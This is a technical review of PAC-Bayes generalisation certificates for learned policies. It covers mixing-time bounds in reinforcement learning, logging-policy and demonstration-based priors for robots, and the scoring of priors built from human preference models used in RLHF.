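Some experiments suggest that short descriptions reflect real structure. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, any network that fitted the shuffled labels needed a file larger than the training data. When they shuffled the pixels instead, convolutional networks, which are designed for images, became harder to compress and lost their advantage over fully connected ones. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that random weights in a wide network produce the functions of much narrower networks disproportionately often. A prior over weights can therefore favour simple functions even if nobody designed it to.

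But the policies with the best bounds often don't perform best. Zhu and colleagues' student models are less accurate than the teachers they imitate. Lotfi and colleagues get better bounds for networks with fewer weights, although larger networks tend to generalise better. They suggest that better compression might reverse this, and they claim that compressible networks generalise, but not that only compressible networks do.

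Akinwande and colleagues compared prompts found by search with a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features, using 20 images per class from CIFAR-10. The prompts had a test error of 13.8% and a bound of 63.4%. The linear classifier had a test error of 3.8% but a bound of 259%.

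## Priors from earlier experience and human demonstrations

A robot learning a task has often done something similar before, and people may be able to demonstrate the task. An engineer can build a prior from earlier tasks, logs of past behaviour or demonstrations, provided the certification sample consists of separate data. When policies act over time, the engineer also has to work out how many data points that sample contains.

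### What counts as one data point

Each run counts as one observation, so a vehicle that makes 500 steering decisions in each of 1,000 independent fields provides 1,000 data points. Repeating a run in the same field does not add a data point. Similarly, when Zhu and colleagues certified a language model, extra answers to the same prompt did not add data points.

Some tasks have no natural breaks. Suppose the vehicle patrols one endless field and records a loss between 0 and 1 at every step. Neighbouring steps are closely related, but steps far apart may be almost independent if the vehicle's current position has little influence on where it will be much later. The mixing time measures how long this takes. Zitouni and colleagues write τ(ε) for the number of steps after which the starting state changes the probability of any event by at most ε, and they use the quantity

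τ = min over ε of τ(ε)·((2 − ε)/(1 − ε))²

If the starting state has no influence after 25 steps, ε can be zero and τ is at most 100. Their proof uses an inequality by Paulin, under which the average loss over N steps differs from its expected value by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2Nt²/τ). Hoeffding's inequality gives the same expression without τ for independent steps. N dependent steps therefore give about the same bound as N/τ independent ones, so 100,000 steps with τ = 100 are equivalent to about 1,000 independent steps.

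### The mixing-time bound

Zitouni and colleagues apply this idea to the discounted return, the sum of a run's rewards with the reward at step h multiplied by γ^(h−1), where the discount factor γ is below 1. Let V(Q) be the expected return of policies drawn from Q, and v(Q) the estimate of it from T recorded runs of H steps each. If every reward lies between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors Q at once,

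V(Q) ≥ v(Q) − M·√( τ·(1 − γ^(2H)) / (T·(1 − γ²)) · (KL(Q‖P) + ln(√2/δ)) )

The proof differs from the one for independent fields only in the first of its three steps. A different reward at step h can change the return by at most γ^(h−1)·M. The squares of these amounts add up to M²·(1 − γ^(2H))/(1 − γ²), which gives the fraction in the bound.

The margin shrinks with more runs but not with longer ones. An engineer with T independent runs could therefore also treat each run's return as one data point and use the ordinary bound, which needs no mixing time. For long runs, the mixing-time bound is tighter only if τ is below roughly (1 + γ)/(2(1 − γ)), or about 100 when γ = 0.99. With 100 runs of 500 steps, a KL divergence of 10 and δ = 0.1, the mixing-time bound's margin is 5% of the highest possible return for τ = 4, 25% for τ = 100 and 80% for τ = 1,000. The ordinary bound's margin is 28% for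 any τ.

### A prior that follows the policy

Zitouni and colleagues use their bound in PB-SAC, an algorithm that extends Soft Actor-Critic. Soft Actor-Critic is a standard method that trains a policy network (the actor) alongside a network that predicts future rewards (the critic). In PB-SAC, the prior and the posterior are Gaussian distributions over the actor's weights. Every 20,000 training steps, the algorithm collects 100 new runs and splits them into two parts. It adjusts the posterior to improve the bound on one part and computes the certificate on the other.

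At regular intervals, the algorithm also moves the prior towards the current posterior:

new centre = ι × (posterior's centre) + (1 − ι) × (old centre)

The weight ι starts at 0.99 and then falls, so the prior first moves almost all the way to the posterior and later moves less. If the prior stayed fixed, the KL divergence would grow large enough to pull the policy back towards its starting point. The bound remains valid when the prior moves because the next certificate uses runs collected afterwards.

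The prior matters more for training here than for certification. The second part of the runs does not influence the posterior, so it could serve as an ordinary held-out test set.

The tests used four simulated robots, and the paper plots the certificates over training but does not tabulate them. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the guaranteed return became informative within 100,000 steps and kept tightening as the policy improved. The other robots showed a similar pattern. The policies earned about as much reward as those trained with ordinary Soft Actor-Critic.

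These certificates depend on an estimate of τ, which the algorithm derives from how quickly correlations between rewards, and between features of the state, fade over time. If the true τ is larger than the estimate, the certificate is tighter than it should be. In tests with fixed values between 1 and 1,000, the bound loosened as the value rose. τ cannot be below 4 by definition, so the lowest setting made the bound too tight.

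The argument for the constant in the bound also has a gap. The algorithm collects runs with the policy at the posterior's centre and estimates the returns of other policies by giving more weight to runs that those policies would be more likely to produce. Changing a single action can then alter the weight of a whole run, and so change the estimate by much more than γ^(h−1)·M. A million training steps also produce 50 certificates, each with its own 10% chance of failure.

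### Transfer from an earlier task

A prior that comes from a different task may be misleading. In *PAC-Bayesian Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Milani Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári (2012) tested whether a PAC-Bayes bound can detect a misleading prior. They kept one policy fixed and learned its value function, which predicts the discounted return from each state. Their prior and posterior are distributions over value functions.

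A correct forecast for the current state equals, on average, the next reward plus γ times the forecast for the next state. The squared difference between the two sides therefore provides a check that doesn't require waiting for the full return. Their bound on a forecast's mean squared error has the form

error ≤ ( average squared difference + margin − correction for chance ) / (1 − γ)²

The margin contains KL(Q‖P) and constants that depend on how fast the process mixes. The correction removes the differences that even a perfect forecast would show, since rewards and transitions are partly random. Dividing by (1 − γ)² multiplies the bound by 100 for γ = 0.9 and by 10,000 for γ = 0.99, so the bound is weak when distant rewards matter. Zitouni and colleagues avoid this factor by bounding the return directly.

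The experiment used the mountain car problem, in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. Milani Fard and colleagues learned a value function for the original problem from a very large sample and centred a Gaussian prior on its weights. They then made two altered versions of the problem and collected 100 five-step runs from each. One version doubled the effect of the car's acceleration. The other replaced the reward for reaching the goal with one that falls as the car climbs.

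For each version they estimated the weights from the new data alone and then considered posteriors centred at

(λ × old weights + new weights) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 0, the old task has no influence, and with λ = 1, which corresponds to ordinary Bayesian inference, the two estimates count equally. They chose the λ that gave the smallest PAC-Bayes bound. The table shows the average squared error of the forecasts over 100 repetitions.

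| Method | Stronger acceleration | Different reward |
|---|---|---|
| New data only (λ = 0) | 2.35 | 0.03 |
| Bayesian inference (λ = 1) | 1.03 | 2.38 |
| λ chosen by the bound | 1.03 | 0.07 |
| Value of λ chosen | 1 | 0.06 |

When the old task was similar, the bound led to full use of the prior, which more than halved the error. When the reward was different, the old weights made up only about 6% of the average. The resulting error was twice that from using the new data alone, but 1/34 of the error from Bayesian inference.

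Raising λ from 0 to 1 halves the distance to the prior's centre, which cuts the distance term in the KL divergence to a quarter. If the old weights are wrong, a higher λ also worsens the fit to the new data. The method can discount a misleading prior only if there are enough data for the worse fit to outweigh the smaller divergence.

### The logging policy as a prior

Many records of decisions come from systems already in use, and the policy that made those decisions is called the logging policy. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) describes off-policy learning as learning a new policy from such records without further trials.

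The logging policy is a natural choice of prior. It existed before the log, so it does not depend on the certification sample, and its operator presumably considered it good enough to use. If the operator updated it during logging, only the initial version is a valid prior.

Suppose a fleet's existing controller picks a side at random at the start of each field, right with probability 0.1 and left with probability 0.9, and passes every obstacle in the field on that side. We can treat the controller as a prior with probability 0.1 on "always right" and 0.9 on "always left". Each logged run then comes from a single policy drawn from the prior.

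The engineer estimates the risk of a posterior Q from the log by multiplying the loss in each run by the ratio Q(π)/P(π), where π is the policy drawn for that run. If Q puts all its weight on "always right", the ratio is 10 for runs on the right and the divergence is ln 10, or 2.3. A weighted loss can be as high as 10, so the margin of the ordinary bound grows tenfold. The table gives the result for 1,000 logged runs and δ = 0.05.

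| Probability of "right" in the log | Ratio Q/P | KL divergence | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 2.3 | 69 |
| 1% | 100 | 4.6 | 766 |

The divergence stays small throughout, and almost all of the increase comes from the weights. A bound that accounts for the variance of the weighted losses would be tighter, but no bound can make up for the scarcity of data on choices the logging policy rarely made. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, treats this as the main limit on learning from logs. If the log leaves out situations that the target policy would reach, reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions, however simple the task.

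The engineer also has to decide how to express the logging policy as a distribution over policies. Suppose a recommendation system chooses among ten equally likely items. If the prior draws an item separately for every possible user, a posterior that fixes the choices for 1,000 users has a KL divergence from the prior of 1,000 × ln 10, or about 2,300, and the bound is vacuous. If the prior is a Gaussian centred on the logging policy's weights, the divergence depends on how far the weights move rather than on the number of users, because one change in the weights affects many users at once.

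Engineers often cap the largest weights to reduce variance. Zitouni and colleagues point out that if rewards are never negative, capping cannot raise the expected value of the estimated return, so a guaranteed minimum return stays valid. Aouali smooths the weights and uses a PAC-Bayes analysis to derive pessimistic training objectives, which favour policies with a high guaranteed reward over those with a high but uncertain estimate.

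The thesis also reports that, with very many actions, how hard an objective is to optimise can matter more than how accurate the estimates are. On data sets with up to a million actions, objectives that were easier to optimise led to better policies than more sophisticated estimators did.

### A prior learned from people

People can supply a prior by demonstrating a task or judging which behaviour they prefer. *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (Ren, Veer and Majumdar, 2020) uses demonstrations to build a prior over policies for robots with cameras.

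Their method has two stages. In the first, they train two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder, on the demonstrations. The encoder turns each demonstration into a Gaussian distribution over z, a list of five or ten numbers. The decoder receives z and the current camera image and is trained to reproduce the demonstrator's action. Training penalises encoder distributions that are far from a standard Gaussian, so that values of z drawn from the standard Gaussian also lead to sensible actions. This penalty is a KL divergence, but it is not used in the certificate.

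They then freeze the decoder. Each value of z now defines one policy, and the standard Gaussian over z is a prior over policies.

The second stage uses fresh environments to fit the posterior, another Gaussian over z whose centre and spread are chosen to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. The physics simulator doesn't provide gradients, so the optimisation tries random values of z and shifts the Gaussian towards those that did well. The demonstrations may come from a different distribution than the fresh environments, and may even be bad, since a poor prior loosens the bound without invalidating it.

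In one task, a robot arm has to grasp a mug and lift it by 10 cm. The team collected 300 demonstrations in a simulator in about an hour by specifying five grasps along the rim in each of 60 scenes. Policies drawn from the resulting prior succeeded in 83.3% of new scenes. After tuning on 500 fresh scenes, the PAC-Bayes bound certified a success rate of at least 93.0% with 99% confidence, and the measured rate in 500 test scenes was 98.4%. On a real arm, the policies picked up 74 of 75 mugs in three sets of trials.

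The certificate is this tight partly because the posterior is a distribution over ten numbers instead of all the weights of a network. Ren and colleagues list the centre and spread of a mug posterior from a run with 1,000 scenes, which give a KL divergence from the prior of 3.7. Restricting the prior to a target set that has 2.5% probability under it would give the same divergence.

Suppose the posterior from 500 scenes had a similar KL divergence, and its failure rate during tuning was 1.6%, the same as in the test scenes. Their formula then gives a bound of 7.0% on the failure rate, which matches the reported certificate. With a divergence of zero, the bound would still be 6.0%. Moving away from the prior therefore widened the margin by about one point but reduced failures by about 15 points. The untuned prior would have had a certified success rate of only about 74%.

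In the pushing task, the arm must push a box into a target region, guided by an overhead camera. The hard version allows a wider range of starting positions. In the navigation task, a wheeled robot must get past a table and a chair using its own camera. Collecting the demonstrations took about 90 minutes for each task, with 300 for pushing and 200 for navigation.

| Task | Fresh environments | Prior | Certified | Measured in simulation | Real robot, three sets |
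|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugs | 500 | 83.3% | 93.0% | 98.4% | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| Pushing, easy | 500 | 84.2% | 86.1% | 92.9% | – |
| Pushing, easy | 1,000 | 84.2% | 88.8% | 93.7% | 80.0%, 86.7%, 93.3% |
| Pushing, easy | 2,000 | 84.2% | 90.4% | 94.5% | – |
| Pushing, hard | 500 | 74.9% | 75.4% | 86.3% | – |
| Pushing, hard | 1,000 | 74.9% | 79.1% | 86.4% | 80.0%, 80.0%, 80.0% |
| Pushing, hard | 2,000 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 86.4% | – |
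| Navigation | 500 | 65.4% | 72.3% | 79.1% | – |
| Navigation | 1,000 | 65.4% | 74.1% | 79.9% | – |

Adding environments mostly tightened the certificates. On the hard pushing task, going from 500 to 2,000 environments raised the certified rate by 5.6 points but the measured rate by only 0.1. The frozen decoder may explain the small gain in the measured rate, because further tuning cannot help if no value of z gives a better policy.

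Two of the three sets of easy pushing trials on the real robot fell below the certified success rate of 88.8%. Ren and colleagues suspect imperfect depth images from the real camera and small differences between the simulated and real dynamics, neither of which the theorem covers. Chance could also explain the shortfall. Each set had only 15 blocks, and if every push succeeded with probability 88.8%, about 23% of sets would have 12 successes or fewer.

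The comparison is also inexact, because the certified figure is one minus the average loss, while the figures for the real robot appear to be counts of successful pushes. The loss for pushing depends on how far the box ends up from the target region.

All the simulated mugs came from 50 digital models, which the team divided among demonstrations, tuning and testing, and then randomly rescaled to create many different mugs. The 500 tuning scenes therefore contain fewer than 50 basic shapes, and the 93.0% certificate applies to further rescaled versions of those shapes.

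For a guarantee about new shapes, each shape would be one data point, and even 50 shapes with no failures could not certify a failure rate below about 13%. The test scenes used different models, so the measured 98.4% is good evidence that the policy handles new shapes, but the theorem does not guarantee this. Similarly, all the navigation runs took place in one simulated home with changing furniture.

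### Why a varied prior can beat its average

Tuning can greatly improve a prior that contains some good policies among many mediocre ones. In the mug task, the demonstrations and the samples from the prior both included grasps all along the rim. After tuning, the arm grasped each mug at roughly the same place.

Ren and colleagues tested whether this variety helps in the navigation task. They built one prior under which the robot took many routes and a second under which it nearly always took the same one, through a small gap on the left. The two priors had similar success rates before tuning, but afterward the first reached 79.9% and the second 70.6%. In some of the fresh environments the small gap was too narrow, or another piece of furniture stood behind it, and the second prior offered no alternative route.

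The prior split evenly between a perfect predictor and a coin-flipper had the same advantage. Restricting a prior to the better-performing half of its probability mass gives a posterior whose KL divergence from the prior is only ln 2, but this doesn't improve performance if all the policies do equally well.

The variety helps only if it lies between policies. A single policy that picks its route at random also produces varied behaviour, but the posterior cannot put more weight on its better routes. Variety between policies doesn't help either if every value of z has the same average performance across environments, even if each works well in some and badly in others. The navigation result comes from one task and one pair of priors, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it matters.

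### Practice in made-up environments

A robot can also gain earlier experience in artificial environments that only roughly resemble the real ones. In *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021) used hollow cylinders as stand-ins for mugs. They generated 50 collections of 50 cylinders each and trained one policy on each collection. Their prior gives these 50 policies equal probability, and the posterior changes the probabilities according to how the policies perform on mugs. The KL divergence between the posterior and the prior therefore cannot exceed ln 50, about 3.9.

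With the same 500 mugs that Ren and colleagues used for tuning, Agarwal and colleagues certified a success rate of 94.6%, compared with 93.0% for Ren and colleagues. (The paper prints the failure probability as 0.99, apparently a slip for 0.01.) Agarwal and colleagues use a network of the same design and adjust only the distribution over z, leaving the weights fixed, but they do not explain where those weights came from. The weights may have come from the demonstrations, in which case practice on cylinders refined a prior learned from people. The comparison therefore does not show that cylinders make a better prior than demonstrations.

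A second experiment compared two priors for a simulated drone that had to fly through tunnels with 23 obstacles. One prior came from artificial practice in tunnels with 30 obstacles, and the other came from data splitting, which set aside some of the target environments. The loss was the share of planned manoeuvres the drone failed to complete.

| Target environments | Bound on loss, artificial practice | Bound on loss, data splitting |
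|---|---|---|
| 980 | 20.9% | 29.8% |
| 1,480 | 19.6% | 26.0% |
| 4,480 | 16.8% | 21.5% |

The advantage was largest when target environments were scarce, because practicing in artificial environments left all the target ones for certification. Practice in more crowded tunnels generally gave better bounds, even though the target tunnels had only 23 obstacles. The team tried six obstacle counts, and these results are for the best one. Correcting for that choice would add ln 6, about 1.8, to the KL divergence and loosen the bounds slightly.

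### Certifying a forecast of the return

In *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) certify predictions of a fixed policy's returns. They train a simulated robot with an actor-critic method, freeze the policy and run it for 100 episodes. They then train neural networks to predict the discounted return from each state. The PAC-Bayes bound limits the squared error of these predictions.

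The recursive method of Wu and colleagues builds the prior for each predictor from an earlier part of the 100 episodes. In tests on five simulated robots, priors learned from data generally gave tighter bounds than an uninformed prior, and more rounds of recursion usually tightened them further. For a simulated humanoid, six rounds gave bounds about as tight as those the non-recursive methods gave with twice as much data. With well-trained policies, the correlation between the recursive bounds and the actual errors was above 0.9 for almost all the robots.

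A small bound here means that the policy's returns are predictable, but they can still be low, as with a robot that always falls over immediately. A guarantee on the average return needs no prior, because the policy is already fixed. With 100 independent episodes and the same failure probability of 2.5%, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 13.6% of the range of possible returns.

The certificates also treat the recorded returns as independent, although returns from neighbouring steps of an episode share most of their rewards. Tasdighi and colleagues thin out the data to reduce this dependence, but some remains, and their bound has no mixing-time term to account for it.

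### Diffusion policies and the limits of whole-network priors

Many robots that learn from demonstrations now use diffusion policies. Such a policy starts from random numbers and repeatedly removes noise until they become a sequence of actions. It does this with a network trained to predict the noise added to demonstrated actions. *PAC-DP* (Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a PAC-Bayes penalty to this training. The demonstrations are the training sample, and the prior is a Gaussian centred on the network's random initial weights.

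The penalty often helped, especially on difficult tasks or with few demonstrations. On a tool-hanging task with 200 demonstrations, the success rate averaged 82.6% across several settings of the method, compared with 64.3% for an ordinary diffusion policy and 67.9% for a network with random weights but no penalty. With 20 demonstrations of picking up a can, the best setting reached 90.6%, compared with 78.1% for the ordinary policy.

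These results have no certificate because the training objective multiplies the KL divergence by a factor between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and a valid bound requires the full divergence. On most tasks, factors above 10⁻⁵ made performance worse because the penalty kept the network too close to its random starting point. The full divergence is therefore probably far too large for a useful bound. Ren and colleagues could certify their policies because they had already fixed the decoder using demonstrations, leaving only a few numbers to tune.

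The loss also differs from the one that matters to users. Yeganegi and colleagues penalise errors in predicting noise, and a policy can reduce those errors while getting worse at the task. When two robot arms had to cooperate to move an object, the prediction error fell from 0.062 to 0.022, but the success rate also fell, from 76.1% to 70.1%.

On a real arm, their policies succeeded in all 200 trials. The arm performed 20 planned movements, five for each of four tasks, and ran each one ten times without sensor feedback. The trials therefore provide only 20 data points about new starting positions.

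## Human preference models as priors, and how to score them

People can also contribute to a prior by judging behaviour instead of demonstrating it. Developers of AI assistants show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a network to give the preferred answer a higher score. The resulting human preference model can score answers that nobody has judged. A prior over policies built from this model tightens the bound only if it makes good policies more probable.

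### From approval scores to a prior

Start with a base prior P₀, such as a Gaussian over a network's weights. Let J(π) be the predicted approval of a policy π, meaning the average score of its answers to prompts outside the certification sample. For a number β ≥ 0 fixed in advance, the preference-weighted prior is

P_β(π) = P₀(π)·exp(β·J(π)) / E_P₀[exp(β·J)]

With β = 0 this is the base prior. A higher β moves more probability to policies with high predicted approval. For a target policy π*, taking logarithms gives

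ln P_β(π*) − ln P₀(π*) = β·J(π*) − ln E_P₀[exp(β·J)]

The right-hand side is the gain from the preference model, which is the amount by which it reduces the target policy's complexity term, ln(1/P(π*)). The preference model helps if the gain is positive and hurts if it is negative. For a target set G, we replace β·J(π*) with the log of the average of exp(β·J) under the base prior restricted to G.

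Adding the same constant to every policy's score leaves the gain unchanged. This matters because comparisons between answers determine only the differences between scores.

Dividing by β shows that the gain is positive when

J(π*) > (1/β)·ln E_P₀[exp(β·J)]

The right-hand side is an average that gives extra weight to high scores. For small β it is close to the ordinary mean, and as β grows it approaches the highest score of any policy under the base prior. So it is not enough for people to prefer the target to a typical policy.

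The preference-weighted prior has the same form as the Gibbs posterior, with approval in place of the negative empirical risk. If the scores were grades on separate test cases, the prior would be an ordinary data-dependent prior. A preference model can grade far more answers than people can, but any systematic errors it makes also shape the prior.

### The risk of a large β

Suppose the base prior gives probability 10⁻⁵ to policies that answer correctly and 10⁻⁹ to policies that write persuasive but wrong answers. The preference model predicts an approval of 0.9 for the correct policies, overrates the persuasive ones at 1.0, and scores all others at 0.5. The last column shows the margin for the restricted prior with n = 500 prompts and δ = 0.05.

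| β | Probability of correct policies | Probability of persuasive, wrong policies | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001 | 10⁻⁹ | 13.5 |
| 20 | 0.029 | 0.00002 | 10.2 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.005 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 8.9 |
| 200 | 0.00002 | 0.99998 | 13.3 |
| 300 | 10⁻⁹ | nearly 1 | 16.6 |

The preference model works almost perfectly at β = 40 but loses nearly all of its benefit at β = 200, even though it overrates only one policy in a billion.

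The derivative of ln P_β(π*) with respect to β is J(π*) − E_Pβ[J], where the average is over the preference-weighted prior P_β. Raising β therefore helps only while the target policy π* scores higher than the average under that prior, and the best β is where the two scores are equal. In the example, the average reaches 0.9 at β ≈ 44.

If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the gain lies between −β and β, so a small β limits both the damage from a bad preference model and the benefit from a good one. With β = 20, the worst possible model could raise the gap only from 13.5 to 19.6 points. With β = 5, a perfect model could not raise a probability of 10⁻⁵ above 0.0015.

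### A scoring procedure

The following procedure measures whether a preference model has improved a prior:

1. Set the certification sample aside. Build the base prior and the preference model, and choose β and a baseline prior, without looking at it.
2. Choose an error threshold, such as 5%, and count a policy as good if its empirical risk on the certification sample is no higher.
3. Draw policies from the preference-weighted prior and estimate its mass on good policies from the share that are good.
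4. Convert this mass into a gap of √((ln(1/mass) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).
5. Do the same for the baseline prior, using the same cases, and compare the two gaps.

The set of good policies can depend on the certification sample because the prior restricted to that set is a posterior. An engineer who wants to keep the prior with the smaller gap should use δ/2 in both calculations, which adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to each numerator.

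The table works this out for 500 cases and δ = 0.05, with a uniform prior as the baseline.

| Prior | Mass on good policies | ln(1/mass) | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10⁻⁵ | 11.5 | 13.5 |
| Good preference model | 0.2 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Bad preference model | 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 18.6 |
| Even mixture of bad and uniform | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.2 | 13.8 |
| Even mixture of good and uniform | 0.1 | 2.3 | 9.5 |

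The good preference model makes good policies 20,000 times as likely as the uniform prior does, which reduces the gap by about a third. The uniform prior would need about 1,110 cases instead of 500 to get the same gap. With 500 cases, the gap cannot fall below 8.2 points however good the prior is. With a threshold of 5% and the good preference model as the prior, the certified error rate would be at most 14.2%.

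No published study appears to have scored a preference model in this way. The closest precedent is Flynn and colleagues' comparison of priors on bandit problems. They used the same bound for all the priors wherever the method allowed, so that differences between the guarantees came from the priors.

Developers usually test a preference model by measuring how often it picks the better of two answers. This accuracy is a poor substitute for the score above. In the earlier example, a test on answers from typical policies would almost never include answers from the policies that dominate the prior at β = 200, which are persuasive but wrong.

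### Mixtures and zero mass

An engineer who is unsure about a preference model can mix its prior with a safer one. A mixture that gives weight w to a prior P gives every set of policies at least w times its probability under P, so the penalty for reaching the target is at most ln(1/w) higher than under P alone. An even mixture adds at most ln 2, or about 0.69, to the penalty under the better of the two priors. Mixing in the uniform prior therefore lowers the bad preference model's penalty from 18.6 to 13.8 points.

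The weights need not be equal. With 90% on the preference model and 10% on the uniform prior, the gap is 9.2 points if the model is good and 14.4 if it is bad.

Mixing is especially important when a prior might give good policies zero probability, because the penalty for choosing them is then infinite, however large the sample. Exponential weighting alone never causes this, because with finite scores every policy keeps some of its base probability. A hard filter can cause it, for example by discarding every policy that scores below 0.6. If a filter removes every good policy, mixing it evenly with the uniform prior still gives a gap of only 13.8 points.

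The same method helps choose β. If we mix five priors equally, each with a different β, the KL term is at most ln 5, or about 1.6, larger than with the best of the five. If the best prior has a gap of 9.2 points, the mixture's gap is at most 10.0. Milani Fard and colleagues similarly used their bound to decide how much to trust an earlier task.

### Why the mass is hard to estimate

A mass of 0.2 is easy to estimate. If 200 of 1,000 policies drawn from the prior are good, the mass is at least about 0.18 with 95% confidence, and using 0.18 instead of 0.2 hardly changes the gap. But with a mass of 10⁻⁵, the engineer needs about 100,000 draws to find one good policy. After 300,000 draws without a good policy, the engineer could conclude only that the mass is probably below 10⁻⁵, and couldn't distinguish a mass of 10⁻¹² from zero.

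Even a large mass can be hard to measure under a preference-weighted prior, because the prior is hard to sample from. A simple method is to draw policies from the base prior and keep each one with probability exp(−β·(1 − J)). In the example with three kinds of policy, correct policies have a mass of 0.18 at β = 25, but this method keeps only about one draw in 220,000. For a large language model, each draw is a complete set of weights, and the engineer has to run the model on many prompts to compute J.

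*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that random search for networks with low training loss has been tried only on very simple tasks. It proposes an algorithm that starts from a trained network and estimates the probability, under a Gaussian or uniform prior, of the region around it where networks behave similarly. If every network in that region is good, the region's true probability is a lower bound on the probability of all good networks, since there may be others elsewhere. A certificate needs a lower bound, but the algorithm's estimate could be higher than the region's true probability.

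The mass is easy to compute when the prior covers only a short list of policies. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, consider a uniform prior over M checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). The KL divergence is then at most ln M. If one of 20 checkpoints is good, the uniform prior gives a gap of 9.9 points with 500 cases. A preference model could reduce that gap by at most 1.7 points, by putting all the prior mass on the good checkpoint. The checkpoints must not depend on the certification sample.

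### Two different KL terms

Developers also use preference models to tune language models, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual training objective contains a KL divergence, but not the one in a PAC-Bayes bound. Let s(x, y) be the preference model's score for answer y to prompt x, and let π_ref be the model before tuning. Training looks for a policy π that maximises, on average over prompts,

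E[s(x, y)] − b·KL(π(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x))

where the answers y come from π and b sets the strength of the penalty. Without restrictions on π, the best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(s(x, y)/b) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. This has the same form as the preference-weighted prior, with 1/b in place of β, but it reweights answers instead of policies.

| | KL divergence in the bound | KL penalty in RLHF |
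|---|---|---|
| Compares | Two distributions over policies | Two policies' distributions over answers |
| Starting point | Prior fixed before the certification sample | Reference model |
| Purpose | Sets part of the margin on new cases | Keeps the tuned model near the reference model |
| Two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units | Can be very large for narrow Gaussians around them | Zero |

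If we draw a policy from Q or from P and let it answer a prompt, the KL divergence between the two resulting distributions of answers is at most KL(Q‖P). A small divergence over policies therefore implies a small change in average behaviour, but the converse does not hold.

The RLHF penalty can be read as Bayesian inference. The reference model is a prior over answers, exp(s/b) acts as the likelihood, where s is an answer's score and b is the penalty's weight, and the tuned model approximates the posterior. This explains why the penalty preserves variety. Without it, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring answer, or choose among those tied for the highest score. The Gibbs posterior in PAC-Bayes solves the same kind of problem.

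But the Bayesian reading gives no guarantee about new prompts. Its "evidence" is the preference model's score, and its formula lacks the sample size and failure probability that appear in a PAC-Bayes bound.

Tang and colleagues derive a bound that contains both KL terms. The per-answer penalty is part of the objective whose true value they bound, and KL(Q‖P) appears only in the error from using a finite sample. Implementations often clip the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities to [−t, t]. The sampling error then has a factor of 1 + 2bt, which doubles it when b = 0.05 and t = 10. Clipping also changes the objective, and the bound includes a separate term for this.

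Their bound has another term for errors of the preference model:

A·√L

L is the model's mean squared error on the kind of answers it learned from. A is at least 1 and measures how far the tuned policy's answers have moved away from those answers. Suppose the typical error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the tuned policy gives only answers of a type that made up 1% of the training data. A can then be 10, which makes the term as large as the whole scale. More certification prompts do not reduce the term. An engineer usually cannot compute it either, because L is measured against the true reward, which comparisons between answers do not reveal.

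The engineer can avoid this term by certifying the policy with human grades. Zhu and colleagues point out that the reward in their bound need not match the one used in training, so the engineer could tune on a preference model's scores and compute the empirical risk from people's grades on separate prompts. The guarantee would then apply to those grades, including any errors in them.

### Bounding the preference model's own errors

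A preference model is itself learned, so we can also ask how often it will misrank new pairs of answers. *Reward Model Generalization for Compute-Aware Test-Time Reasoning* (2025) applies an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound, with a prior and a posterior over the preference model's parameters. The bound has a single KL divergence for the whole sample of comparisons, so the margin shrinks with more data unless the divergence grows equally fast. Other guarantees use no prior. For example, in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, Im and Li (2024) analyse a method that tunes a language model directly on comparisons, and track how the scores of preferred and rejected answers separate during training.

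*VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different kind of bound. Its preference model uses the prompt to infer how much weight people would give to objectives such as honesty and helpfulness, and uses the prompt and answer together to infer features of the answer such as coherence. Both inferences are probability distributions, and a final network turns random draws from them into a score. Training penalises the KL divergence of these distributions from fixed priors.

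Their theorem uses McAllester's 1999 margin, with a divergence D that adds up these KL divergences over all N training comparisons:

error on new pairs ≤ training error + √( (D + ln(1/δ) + (5/2)·ln N + 8) / (2N − 1) )

If the average divergence per comparison is k, then D = N·k, and the margin stays above √(k/2) however large N is. The complexity penalty therefore becomes small with enough data, as expected in the paper, only if k is small. For a margin below 10 points, k would have to be below 0.02.

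This bound can never fall below 50%, the error rate of a coin toss. If the features came from the prior instead of the answers, both answers' features would have the same distribution, and the model would rank at least half of the pairs wrongly (the theorem counts ties as errors). By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of k can change the probability of an error by at most √(k/2), so the training error is at least ½ − √(k/2) on average. The bound adds a margin larger than √(k/2) to the training error, which brings the total above ½.

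The theorem also leaves out the trained weights of the networks that infer the objectives and features. Those weights depend on the data, so a standard PAC-Bayes bound would need a prior over them. Liu and colleagues conclude that their method has a tighter bound than an ordinary preference model, but they report no value for either bound.

In experiments, the method raised accuracy on a cleaned set of comparisons from 89.0% for an ordinary preference model to 92.4%, and on a separate set of safety comparisons from 76.7% to 85.4%. The training labels came from GPT-4 rather than people, so these figures measure how well the method predicts another model's judgements. They also provide little evidence about prior mass, which depends on how the preference model scores whole policies, including rare ones.

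### How limited feedback limits a prior

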